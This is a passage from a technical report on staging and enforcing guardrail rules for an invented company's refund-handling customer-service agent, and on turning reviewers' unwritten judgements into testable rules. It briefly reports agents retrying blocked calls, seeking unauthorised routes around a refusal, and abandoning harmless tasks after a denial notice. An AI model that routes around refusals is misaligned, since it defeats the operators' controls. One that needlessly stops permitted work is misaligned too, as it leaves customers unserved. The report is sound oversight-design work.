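In the warn stage, the team sees for the first time how the agent reacts, and a mistaken warning usually leads to one extra request to the model instead of denying a customer a refund. The call still goes through if the agent repeats it, so a hard rule shouldn't stay in this stage for long. AgentCore's switch for each rule offers only logging and enforcement, so the company's own gateway software has to provide the two stages in between.

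### Conditions for moving up and for going back

Gait's *Policy Rollout Guide* describes a similar order for a command-line policy checker. Teams test policy files on sample requests, then simulate decisions until false positives fall to a threshold they choose. Next, they do a dry run on selected high-risk tools, then require approvals for those tools, and finally move to full enforcement. Full enforcement has to wait if any high-risk tool can still run without passing the check. This is one project's advice about its own tool, and the guide reports no results from a rollout.

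Gait's dry run doesn't execute the tool, so using it on the invented company's live refunds would stop all 2,000 a day. The dry run belongs in a test environment. Gait's checker returns its verdict as an exit code: 0 for allow, 3 for block, 4 for approval and 6 for invalid input. In simulation the code stays at 0, so if somebody leaves the simulation option on, software that reads only the code will allow everything.

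Gait gives conditions for moving forward but none for moving back. The invented company writes both:

| Stage | Enter when | Stop when | Rollback step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The rule flags its test request and ignores one just inside the limit | A daily test request gives the wrong result | Remove the rule and repair it |
| Warn | Reviewers have explained every group of flips from 14 days, and the rule's owner accepts the expected false blocks | Completed tasks fall by more than one percentage point | Return the rule to logging |
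| Require approval | Staff have time for the expected number of held calls | The average wait exceeds 30 minutes | Return the rule to warning, and have staff decide the calls already held |
| Block | Over two weeks, staff approved no more than two held calls | Staff confirm more than two false blocks in a week | Return the rule to approval |

In the approval stage, staff approve or reject every call the rule would block. The revised rule on order totals, for example, should catch about four double payments a fortnight. If staff reject all four, legitimate refunds could still make up as much as 53% of the calls it stops, because four cases are too few to rule that out. But at two held calls a week, even 53% would mean only about one false block a week, so for a rule that rarely applies, the number of false blocks is a better guide than the percentage.

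Some rules never reach the last stage. The rule on refunds over 100 dollars stays at approval because its purpose is to get a person's decision. Others can skip a stage. If the ban on opening another customer's order shows no unexplained flips, the company can move it straight from logging to blocking, because nobody can take back a disclosed address.

A rollback is safe only if the old safeguard still exists, so the company leaves the sentence about confirmation in the agent's prompt throughout the rollout. Any change to AWS's temporal rules, including a rollback, ends open sessions.

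### Limiting how many customers a bad rule reaches

The team starts enforcing one rule at a time. If it started enforcing three at once and complaints rose, it wouldn't know which one to withdraw. It starts with the refund tool and leaves order look-ups until last, because nearly every conversation needs a look-up. The customer-service agent goes before finance's nightly script because the agent can read a refusal and ask for approval, whereas the script will only record a failed job.

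Starting with customers in one country limits any mistake to that country, but the results apply only to similar customers. If none of them are gift recipients, a week without problems is no evidence that the look-up rule works for gifts.

A rule can also start on a share of traffic, and here the team should assign customers rather than calls. If the gateway enforced a rule on a random 10% of calls, an agent that repeated a refused call would have a 90% chance of getting it through. Instead, the gateway can derive a fixed number from 0 to 99 from each customer's account number and add it to the request:

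```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  context.rollout_bucket < 10 &&
  context.refunded_cents + context.amount_cents
    > context.paid_cents + context.return_postage_cents
};
```

A second copy without the first condition stays in `LOG_ONLY` and keeps counting flips among the other 90%. Cedar skips the prohibition if a refund request lacks the number, so the gateway must reject any such request.

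The remaining customers serve as a comparison group. If about 90% of tasks normally succeed, a week with 5,600 tasks under the new rule can reveal a drop of roughly one percentage point in the success rate.

Enforcing a rule on a share of traffic works only if the rule applies often. At 10% of traffic, the rule on totals would stop one refund every five weeks, so the team would learn almost nothing while nine in ten double payments went out. At the same share, a ban on searching orders by email address would block 120 of the 1,200 searches made each day.

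### What a refused agent does next

Some agents repeat a call after it is blocked. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five open Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer service. When it was told only that a call had not run, the 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions.

Retrying a refused refund wastes time, but if the refund timed out, the first attempt may have gone through and a retry can pay the customer twice. Sankar and colleagues prevent this by reserving a single-use action before the tool runs and keeping the reservation while the outcome is unknown. A related safeguard can also block legitimate work. When Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over successful tasks, in the worst case the rules refused five of six calls to one tool, mainly because the customer's confirmation counted as already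 used. After a time-out, the gateway should check the payment ledger before it pays again or makes the agent ask the customer again.

An agent may also look for another way to the same result, including one that nobody has authorised.

Other agents give up. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server that showed them a notice denying access. Every agent stopped in every run, even though its credentials worked and the task was harmless. Without the notice, they all finished the task. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, and stopping was arguably correct. In customer service, though, giving up usually means handing the case to staff, so the team should count hand-offs as well as complaints.

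Refusing an action halfway through a task can leave earlier steps that can't be fully undone. *Atomix* (2026) describes an agent that books a holiday and then emails a confirmation. The agent can release the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall the email. This report's invented agent causes the same problem if it tells a customer that a refund is on its way and the gateway then refuses it.

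Preventing this is easier than repairing it. *Metis* (2026) settles every pending approval in a batch of calls before any call takes effect, and *Cordon* (2026) holds back outside effects until the whole change has passed validation. The refund agent needs only a simple version, in which it waits for the payment system to confirm a refund before announcing it.

When something goes wrong, the agent needs permission to fix it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* treats permission for an action as including permission to undo it if the condition behind it later fails. For the refund agent, this means a rule against a refund must not block the apology that follows. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) handles failures in a fixed order: retry temporary errors, try an alternative, undo completed steps, then report to the model. Retrying is pointless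 after a policy refusal, because the same call with the same facts will get the same answer. Many systems can't undo completed steps, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability of all.

### Experiments with explained and unexplained refusals

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, compared five responses to a violation, using an agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a benchmark of attacks that try to misdirect agents:

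| Response to a violation | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action and continue with the plan | 38.1% | 0% |
| Stop the tool call and return no result | 44.6% | 0% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 62.1% | 11.9% |
| Name the broken rule, ask for a new plan and stop the call | 63.3% | 0% |

The same agent completed 61.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it, so the last response did not measurably reduce task completion. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for that response, 63.6% and 0.1%. The first row shows zero because the benchmark is full of attacks. On ordinary traffic, ending the task would prevent completion only when a rule applied.

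The fourth response resembles the warn stage. With that response, a third of attacks that planted instructions in tool-call results still succeeded, which is a good reason to move hard rules past the warn stage quickly.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their kernel control on coding agents. They took 38 rules from real software projects and generated five recordings of work for each, two that complied with the rule and three that broke it. The agent under test continued from each of the 190 recordings for up to five more steps. A language model then judged the outcome correct if the agent had returned to compliance after a violation or if legitimate work had continued undisturbed.

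When refusals included an explanation, 75.8% of outcomes were right, compared with 53.7% when the same control returned a generic denial. The control detected about three-quarters of the violations in both versions, but agents complied after 97.7% of detections when they received a reason and after 31.4% when they didn't.

The judge also counted 18 of the 76 compliant recordings as wrongly stopped when denials included explanations, compared with one when denials were generic. Zheng and colleagues trace 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. A likely reason for the difference is that agents abandon legitimate work more readily when the refusal sounds convincing. A clear message also makes a bad rule more effective, so the team should fix the rule before improving the wording. The judge and the tested agent ran on the same model, although a second model gave a similar result.

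The "Decision Gate" study, *Think Before You Act* (2026), tested something close to a warn stage. Its gate checks calls that change records, partly with code and partly with a model that answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. It returns a flagged call with feedback up to twice and then lets the next proposal through unchecked, so it can't enforce a hard rule. On 50 simulated airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

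| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Placebo: flag every such call once | 50.0% |

The most important comparison is with the placebo, which flagged calls at random. For GPT-4.1, a second chance alone did not help, and the gain came from flagging the right calls. For gpt-oss-120b, random flags helped as much as the real gate. Each configuration ran only once, and one task is worth two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. Stronger agents also needed the gate less. It sent back 0.08 calls per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.39 for GPT-4.1.

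*Think Before You Act* also describes a second check, for agents that hand a customer over too early. The researchers left it off in the airline tasks because in offline tests it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in tasks the agent had otherwise solved.

Results for customer service are more modest than ActPlane's. When Sankar and colleagues included the violated rule and a hint in their refusals, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. Task success was 72.7% without any check, 68.9% with unexplained refusals and 70.9% with explained ones. The difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

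The gap between 97.7% and 9.1% comes mostly from what the two teams counted as success. Zheng and colleagues counted any agent that dropped the forbidden action, whereas Sankar and colleagues counted only agents that fixed the problem and then did what the customer had asked. The second measure is closer to what the invented company's customers care about. *MetaPermit* (2026) falls in between. After a refusal with a specific reason, agents still finished the user's task in 50% of its targeted attack cases, more often than after a generic or silent refusal, and no attack succeeded.

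### Writing a refusal the agent can act on

*Sapien* (2026) returns the argument that failed, the condition it failed and the source code of that condition. *Environment Steering* (2026) adds where the correct values should come from, and it keeps the earlier work so that the agent can revise one step instead of starting again. For the 140-dollar lamp, the invented company's gateway might return this:

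```json
{
  "status": "needs_approval",
  "request_id": "R-5521",
  "reason": "Refunds over 10000 cents need staff confirmation. This one is 14000 cents.",
  "money_moved": false,
  "next": "Tell the customer that a colleague is checking the refund. Do not send this request again."
}
```

The status shows whether a call is waiting, the gateway refused it, or the gateway couldn't check it because the engine was down. The `money_moved` field shows whether money moved, so the agent doesn't have to guess. The `next` field gives the agent one permitted step, which a limit alone doesn't provide.

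If only one value is acceptable, the refusal message should include it. Sankar and colleagues searched for permitted corrections to 252 refused calls whose arguments were wrong and found one for 88 of them. For 64 of those 88, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. They ran this search afterwards, so no agent received the suggestions.

Some reasons should stay out of the message, because anything the agent reads can end up in its reply to the customer. For an account under fraud review, the gateway should write the full reason to the log and return only a message that a colleague has to handle the refund.

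The team also needs a limit on repeated refusals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the coding agent falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The refund agent averages only five calls per task, so the invented company passes the conversation to staff after the second refusal of the same request.

### Tasks that began before the rule took effect

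If a task lasts 15 minutes on average, about 83 of the company's 8,000 daily tasks are open when a rule changes. How to handle them depends on the facts the rule uses.

The rule on order totals uses the ledger, which is complete for old and new tasks, so the rule can apply to all tasks at once. The rule on message recipients needs the contact addresses from the start of the conversation. The gateway therefore begins recording those addresses well before enforcement, and it marks each task with the version of the rules in force when the task began. Open tasks finish under the old version, but staff take over any that are still open after 24 hours, because an email conversation could otherwise keep an old rule in force for weeks.

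The company can't wait a day to apply a rule against severe harm, so it enforces the rule immediately and gives a person any open task that lacks the necessary facts.

A new rule can interrupt work that the agent has already started. If the agent has refunded the postage on a late delivery and the rule blocks the refund for the goods, somebody has to finish the job by hand. The team can list such orders from the ledger before it starts enforcing the rule.

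A refund may also be waiting for approval when the rules change. The gateway should check it against the current rules once somebody approves it. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact action and to the state of the records it depends on, so an approval lapses if the customer has since received another refund on the order.

### Ten hours of approvals a day

Staff take about three minutes to review each of the 200 daily refunds over 100 dollars, or ten hours a day in total. Moving other rules to the approval stage adds to this time. The first version of the rule on totals would have added six refunds a day, or 18 minutes. Holding 1,200 email searches for approval would add 60 hours, so a ban on those has to go straight from warning to blocking on a small share of traffic.

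Waiting times rise slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty and can handle μ = 20 refunds an hour, while λ refunds an hour arrive at random. If review times vary in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}$$

| Refunds to review per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
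|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42% | 2 minutes |
| 300 | 63% | 5 minutes |
| 400 | 83% | 15 minutes |
| 450 | 94% | 45 minutes |
| 480 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 400 to 450 refunds increases the work by 12.5% but triples the wait. Refunds will therefore queue if a team plans for its reviewers to be busy all day.

Few companies have a reviewer on duty all night. One person working eight hours can review 160 refunds, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. After two weeks, 560 refunds are waiting, and a new one waits three and a half days. Two people working the same eight hours can keep up overall, but about 133 refunds pile up overnight. Clearing them takes until early afternoon because new ones keep arriving.

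The company can add reviewers, raise the threshold or narrow the rule. Asking people to review faster is the worst option. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who approve requests all day stop paying close attention to them.

### When nobody decides in time

A held refund can't wait forever, so the company sets a limit of 24 hours. If an expired request counted as approved, then with a single reviewer the company would soon be paying about 40 refunds a day that nobody had looked at. The number would be highest on the busiest days and when somebody flooded the queue on purpose. If an expired request counts as refused, the company keeps the money, and a person can still pay the refund later.

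Refusing a payment also harms a customer who was owed the money. The gateway therefore returns "expired" instead of "denied", the agent tells the customer that the review is taking longer than usual, and the request goes to the top of the staff's list.

The argument for refusal holds only if delay does less harm than a mistake. When an agent asks to freeze a stolen bank card, delay causes the harm, and the bank can easily lift a mistaken freeze. In such cases, a missed deadline should alert a second person, and the bank might reasonably let the freeze go ahead.

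### Emergency exceptions

Suppose a carrier loses a lorry carrying 300 of the example company's parcels, each worth between 100 and 250 dollars. Reviewing the refunds one by one would take 15 hours. Without a planned exception, somebody will probably switch off the rule, or the whole policy engine.

The company decides in advance who may grant an exception. An exception to the approval rule requires approval from both the head of support (or a named deputy) and a second person from finance. Neither the agent nor the engineer who operates the gateway can grant one. But anyone on duty may activate the emergency rule that forbids all refunds, because late refunds do less damage than wrong ones.

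An exception covers one rule and a fixed list of orders. It ends automatically after eight hours, and extending it requires a new decision. Because a Cedar prohibition outweighs every permission, adding a `permit` would have no effect, so the exception has to be part of the prohibition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount_cents > 10000 }
unless {
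  context has approved_cents &&
  context.approved_cents == context.amount_cents
}
unless {
  context has exception_limit_cents &&
  context.amount_cents <= context.exception_limit_cents
};
```

The gateway supplies `exception_limit_cents`, here 25,000, only if the order is on the list and the exception hasn't expired. The rules on order totals and fraud review still apply during the emergency, so nobody gets paid twice.

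The log records who asked for the exception, who granted it, the reason, the orders it covered, the start and end times, and every refund that relied on it. Someone who wasn't involved reads this entry the next working day. If the company grants the same exception three times in a quarter, the rule is wrong and its owner should change it. Some rules get no exceptions, such as the rule against sending one customer's address to another, because nobody at the company can think of an emergency in which the agent should do that.

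### Signs of a bad rollout

| Sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One task contains the same refusal again and again | The message doesn't give a next step | Pass the task to staff and rewrite the message |
| The gateway refuses nearly every call to one tool | The rule blocks a step that it also requires | Return the rule to logging |
| Refusals rise, but many have no rule attached | The check is failing, not deciding | Treat it as an outage |
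| Hand-offs to staff rise | The agent gives up after a refusal | Read 20 of the conversations before promoting anything else |
| Customers ask about refunds that the agent had announced | The agent writes before the payment succeeds | Correct the messages and pay what the company owes |
| The wait for approval passes 30 minutes | More held calls than staff can review | Withdraw the newest rule from the approval stage |
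| Staff approve almost every held call | The rule is too broad, or reviewers approve by habit | Have a second person judge a sample |
| The gateway lets the daily test refund through | The rule isn't in force | Stop refunds until the test fails as it should |
| The ledger shows refunds that the gateway never allowed | Some refunds take another route | Suspend the key they used |

The third sign is easy to misread because a broken check can look like a strict one. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a check based on a 9-billion-parameter model gave no usable answer for 117 to 124 of 160 requests, depending on the run. The system blocked all of these requests, so a count of prevented actions would have made the check look very effective. Once the researchers forced the model's answers into a fixed format, it returned a usable decision every time, but some of those decisions were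 wrong.

For most of these signs, the team should roll back first and look for the cause afterwards, because the rule keeps logging, so no evidence is lost. The exception is a rule that is currently stopping real harm. If the rule on totals is blocking ten double payments an hour along with two legitimate refunds, it stays on, and a member of staff issues the two refunds by hand.

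## Getting reviewers' unwritten rules into words

The invented company's gateway sends every refund over 100 dollars to a member of staff, but no rule covers how that person decides. The staff handbook has one sentence on it: "Confirm that the refund matches the order and our refund policy." Comparing the refund with the order takes perhaps twenty seconds, but reviewers spend about three minutes on each case because they also make checks that nobody has written down.

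### Why the handbook leaves so much out

People usually write a procedure to train beginners or satisfy an auditor, so it covers the ordinary case. Staff learn the unusual cases later, one at a time, and rarely update the document. At the example company, reviewers also open the customer's earlier orders and the carrier's tracking page. They began doing this after a run of false claims two years ago, and new colleagues learn to do it by watching.

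Asking experts for the missing rules often doesn't work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularised the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1960s, argued that people know more than they can tell. You can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but probably can't explain how. An experienced reviewer may likewise recognise a suspicious refund before she can give a reason. Engineers had the same problem when they built expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules. *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, by Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, calls elicitation a crucial step in the study of expertise and notes that several research traditions have developed methods for it.

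Asking people directly for rules can also produce rules that leave most decisions to case-by-case approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without software backgrounds write four standing rules each for a personal assistant, covering spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. In a simulated day, the assistant then tried several things that nobody had requested, such as buying a lounge pass. These participants approved 67% of such actions when asked, compared with 40% in a group that had no rules and was asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions came back for approval, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later. Still, a reviewer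 asked for a rule about suspicious refunds may well write "check with me".

### Working from real cases

Watching what reviewers do is a better way to start. At the invented company, an analyst sits beside two reviewers for a couple of hours each. She notes which screens they open and where they pause, but saves her questions for later because explaining a decision can change it. By the end she has listed the facts they use: earlier claims, tracking data, recent changes to the account and the customer's photographs.

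Next she collects past decisions. Suppose reviewers refuse 180 of the 6,000 refunds they see in a month, or 3%. A random sample of 300 would contain only about nine refusals, so she takes all 180 and adds 180 approvals for similar products and amounts. For each case she records the facts as they stood on the day of the decision.

She then picks about a dozen cases to discuss. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* lists typical, difficult and memorable cases as material for this kind of interview. Difficult cases, such as a refund that one reviewer passed to another, are the most useful here.

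She uses the critical decision method for the interviews. Gary Klein's website traces the method to a 1988 project with fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. The interviewer chooses a real, non-routine event and takes the expert back through it with prepared but flexible questions. In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) describe the method as an extension of an older technique for studying critical incidents, with added questions about cues, typical cases and fine distinctions. Klein and colleagues had used it with experts including paramedics, structural engineers and programmers, and they list building expert systems among its applications.

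Here is how the questions might go for a 130-dollar refund that a reviewer refused:

| Purpose | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cue | What did you see just before you began to doubt this claim? | The address. I knew I'd seen it before. |
| Describe a typical case | What does an ordinary broken-lamp claim look like? | It's their first claim, a few days after delivery, with a photo of the lamp in its box. |
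| Find the distinction | You approved a claim from the same street that week. What was different? | Those people had never complained about anything. |

The reviewer now has something more definite than a feeling: this was the third damage claim from the address in five months. But she is explaining a decision from memory and may be giving a tidier reason than the one she acted on. To test the explanation, the analyst changes one fact in the case at a time until the answer changes. A second reviewer then judges the same versions without seeing the first reviewer's answers:

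| Change to the case | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Refuse |
| Second claim instead of third | Approve | Approve |
| Third claim in three years instead of five months | Approve | Approve |
| Refund of 60 dollars instead of 130 | Refuse | Refuse |
| The carrier recorded damage to all three parcels | Approve | Approve |
| The address is a block of 60 flats | Approve | Refuse |
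| The customer has another name and postcode | Refuse | Refuse |

The number of claims, the period and the carrier's record matter, but the amount doesn't. To narrow down the period, the analyst tries values in between. Both reviewers refuse at six months, approve at twelve and hesitate in the middle, so the fraud team, which owns this rule, settles on 180 days. The team also decides that in the disputed case, a block of flats, each flat counts separately.

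Changing one fact at a time can miss rules that depend on a combination of facts. A reviewer might approve a refund for a second claim, or for an account with a recently changed email address, but refuse a refund that has both. The analyst should also test a few pairs of facts that came up in the interviews.

### Measuring whether two reviewers agree

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when almost every answer is the same. Two people who each approved 97% of refunds at random would still agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

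$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kappa is only about 0.14 if the reviewers agree on 95% of an ordinary day's refunds, but 0.70 if they agree on 85% of a set in which each refuses half. The second result is much better evidence of a shared rule, even though the raw agreement is lower.

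### Mining the approval log

A dozen interviews can't cover everything in a log of 6,000 reviews a month. Policy mining, a technique from access control research, automatically searches such records for rules. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (2013) presented an algorithm for finding rules based on attributes, such as a person's department, instead of individual names. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) adapted it to operation logs, for organisations whose policy is embedded in a program or not enforced by a computer. Refund reviewers are in a similar position because their policy exists only in what they do.

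Suppose a log shows members of the fraud team opening fraud files 300 times, and nobody else opening any. A mining algorithm can replace all 300 entries with the single rule that members of the fraud team may open fraud files. That rule also lets them open fraud files that nobody has opened yet. The 2014 paper calls such extra permissions over-assignments. Some are unavoidable, since a rule without any would only repeat the log. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues, 2020) instead uses clustering to find patterns in the log entries and extracts rules from them.

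For refunds, each past review becomes a row with the facts and the decision, and the program looks for conditions under which refusals are unusually common. If reviewers refuse 3% of all refunds but 60% of those with three damage claims in 180 days, the program has found their rule without an interview. But it can't tell why they follow the rule, so it can't distinguish a sensible rule from a coincidence.

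In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) had a program learn agents' rules this way. From 60 harmless runs of each of two agent applications, it derived the permitted order of tools, the permitted inputs and numeric limits. In testing, the rules missed 2 of 20 violations and wrongly refused 8 of 80 harmless runs. At that rate of false refusals, the refund agent would fail in 800 tasks a day.

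One published rule permits an agent to read files only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33, apparently because the recorded runs fell between those times. According to the caption, the rule's file pattern limits the agent to two folders, but the last alternative in the pattern, as printed, accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces. A careful reader could catch both problems. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) explicitly aims to produce readable rules. More examples also help. With only ten samples, Abaev and colleagues got input patterns that matched almost anything.

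Other researchers predict the user's decision without writing a rule. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 205 people's choices about sharing data with an assistant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Their model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were counted. Accuracy is a poor measure for the refund log, however, because a program that approved everything would match 97% of the reviewers' decisions but miss all 180 refusals.

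Generalising from a single decision is even riskier. Janus, reviewed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), applies saved rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. The assistant can turn one answer into a broader rule, but Yan notes that in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case could be wrong for a later one.

### Approvals given by habit

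Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing bad happens while their program is learning. An approval log violates that assumption if reviewers approve bad requests without checking them.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing such prompts with an automated check.

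Evidence from outside the company supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was still 61%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

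Suppose refund reviewers also caught only 13.6% of false claims. For every 100 false claims, the log would contain about 86 approvals and 14 refusals, and a mining program would learn to approve false claims. Refund reviewers probably do better because they spend three minutes on each case, but the company should measure their catch rate. Each week it can use test accounts to add a few claims that the fraud team knows are false to the queue, and count how many the reviewers stop. Staff should know about these tests. Decision time is a weaker sign, because a ten-second approval may have been an easy case.

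For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference and recommend separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. A reviewer who refuses a 140-dollar refund might object to the amount or to paying anything at all. The company therefore adds a short field to the review screen where reviewers give the reason for each refusal.

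### Differences, coincidences and unfair patterns

Reviewers may also follow different rules. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, differences between people explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between types of work explained 2%. If one refund reviewer refuses every third claim and another approves them all, the mined rule depends on who worked more shifts that month. The analyst should examine each reviewer's decisions separately before combining them.

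Refusals are also rare enough that some patterns will appear by chance. Suppose a program tests 2,000 combinations of facts that each occur twice a month. If 3% of refunds are refused at random, about two of those combinations will show two refusals out of two. A team can guard against this by keeping only patterns that a reviewer can explain and that appear again in another month's log. Even a consistent pattern of refusals doesn't prove that the customers' claims were false.

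The most harmful mistake would be to turn an unfair habit into a rule. Imagine that 600 of the 6,000 refunds come from one district and that reviewers refuse 36 of them (6%), compared with 144 of the other 5,400 (2.7%). A mining program with access to postcodes might then produce a rule against the district. The cause could be innocent, such as a local depot that damages parcels and so produces more repeat claims. To find out, the analyst sets aside every refund that meets a condition with a stated reason and compares the rest. If the district has a tenth of the refunds but half of the unexplained refusals, reviewers may be reacting to the postcode itself or to something closely linked to it.

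Deleting postcodes from the data isn't enough, because the name of the depot or the customer's language can reveal the same thing. The interviews test for this more directly. In the lamp case, changing only the customer's name and postcode made no difference to either reviewer. If it had, the company would have needed to correct its current reviews as well as keep the pattern out of its rules.

### Who writes the rules for agents today

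Even a reviewer who can state her rule may have no way to put it into force. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products, 26 security plugins and 59 papers, as they stood in April 2026. The paper's account of who writes policy, and in what form, comes down to this:

| Who writes the policy | Usual form | What applies it |
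|---|---|---|
| End users | Natural-language instructions, sometimes blocklists or command-line flags | The model, or ordinary code for lists and flags |
| Developers | Configuration files or program code | A policy engine or a hook in the harness |
| Administrators and security experts | Settings in an admin console, or a specialised policy language | The operating system, a cloud platform or a policy engine |

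Wang and colleagues conclude that users' own policy "collapses to natural language", which the model is only asked to follow. But of the four mechanisms they assign to end users in their table, only two are text files of instructions, one in Claude Code and one in the code editor Cursor. Code enforces the other two, a blocklist in Claude Code and permission flags in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Wang and colleagues also state that 14 of the 21 products support written policies, but the table lists 14 mechanisms in 11 products.

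A rule enforced by code can still be carelessly written. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

The lists and flags in these products mostly name tools or commands, so a refund reviewer can't use them to describe a third damage claim in 180 days. She could add a sentence to the agent's prompt, but she needs an engineer to have it enforced, and the engineer will ask what exactly counts as a claim. Wang and colleagues found four papers in which a model drafts the policy and a person reviews it, but no product that works this way.

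### "I look for anything odd"

That is what the company's most experienced reviewer says when the analyst first asks how she decides. After the interviews and a search of the log, the analyst has four conditions that a program can test, and she counts how often each applied in one month. A refund that meets several conditions appears only under the first:

| Condition | Refunds | Refused | Approved |
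|---|---|---|---|
| The household has made at least three damage claims in 180 days | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| The account's email address changed in the seven days before the claim | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| The customer reported damage before the carrier recorded delivery | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| The refund is higher than the price of the damaged item | 60 | 31 | 29 |
| None of these | 5,785 | 38 | 5,747 |

Together, the four conditions account for 142 of the 180 refusals. The 73 approved refunds that met a condition are just as informative, so the analyst takes them back to the reviewers. In 30 of the 36 repeat claims, the carrier had recorded the damage, which is a legitimate exception. In the other six, the reviewer hadn't opened the customer's history. Of the 29 refunds higher than the price of the item, 27 included postage, so the analyst changes that condition to "higher than the price of the damaged item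 plus postage".

Reviewers approved a third of the refunds that met one of the four conditions, so meeting a condition should send a refund to a person, not block it. Staff already see every refund over 100 dollars, and for now the gateway only displays the condition on their screen. Seeing it there could lead them to stop looking for anything else. If refusals outside the four conditions suddenly fall from 38 a month to five, reviewers have probably become less attentive.

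Those 38 refusals still need judgement. In one, the photograph showed a different model of lamp. In another, the customer said the parcel had arrived crushed, but the box in the picture was intact. Reviewers can explain each refusal afterwards, but they can't list in advance every kind of inconsistency they might find. The analyst therefore writes the remainder as a question for a person: "Does the customer's account fit the evidence?"

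The conditions may also be useful for the smaller refunds that the agent issues without review. But people who make false claims for 40 dollars may behave differently from those who make them for 140, so staff should judge a sample of small refunds before the company applies the conditions to them.

### A record for each rule

An engineer who receives only the sentence "three claims in 180 days" won't know why the limit is three or whom to ask about a hard case. The analyst therefore writes a record for every condition. This is the one for repeat claims:

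| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | Send a damage refund to staff if the household has made at least three damage claims in the past 180 days, including this one. |
| Reason | A household that reports damage this often may be claiming for goods that arrived intact. |
| Source | Interviews with two reviewers; 90 cases in one month's log; the fraud team's decision on the period |
| Examples that meet the condition | A third broken lamp in five months; a third claim in five months for only 60 dollars |
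| Examples that don't | A second claim within a month; a third claim in three years; three claims from three flats in one building |
| Owner | Fraud team |
| Known exceptions | The carrier recorded the damage to all the parcels. |

The examples can serve as the first tests when an engineer translates the rule into a policy language. The reason is useful when circumstances change. If the carrier starts photographing every parcel as it is opened at the door, the fraud team can see from the reason that the rule may no longer be needed.

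The question about the customer's account also gets a record, with an owner and examples but no testable condition. Reviewers add a line to the record whenever they refuse a refund on that ground. If "the photograph shows another product" appears five times in a month, the analyst can consider making it a fifth condition and has five cases to start from.

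## Turning written rules into tested code

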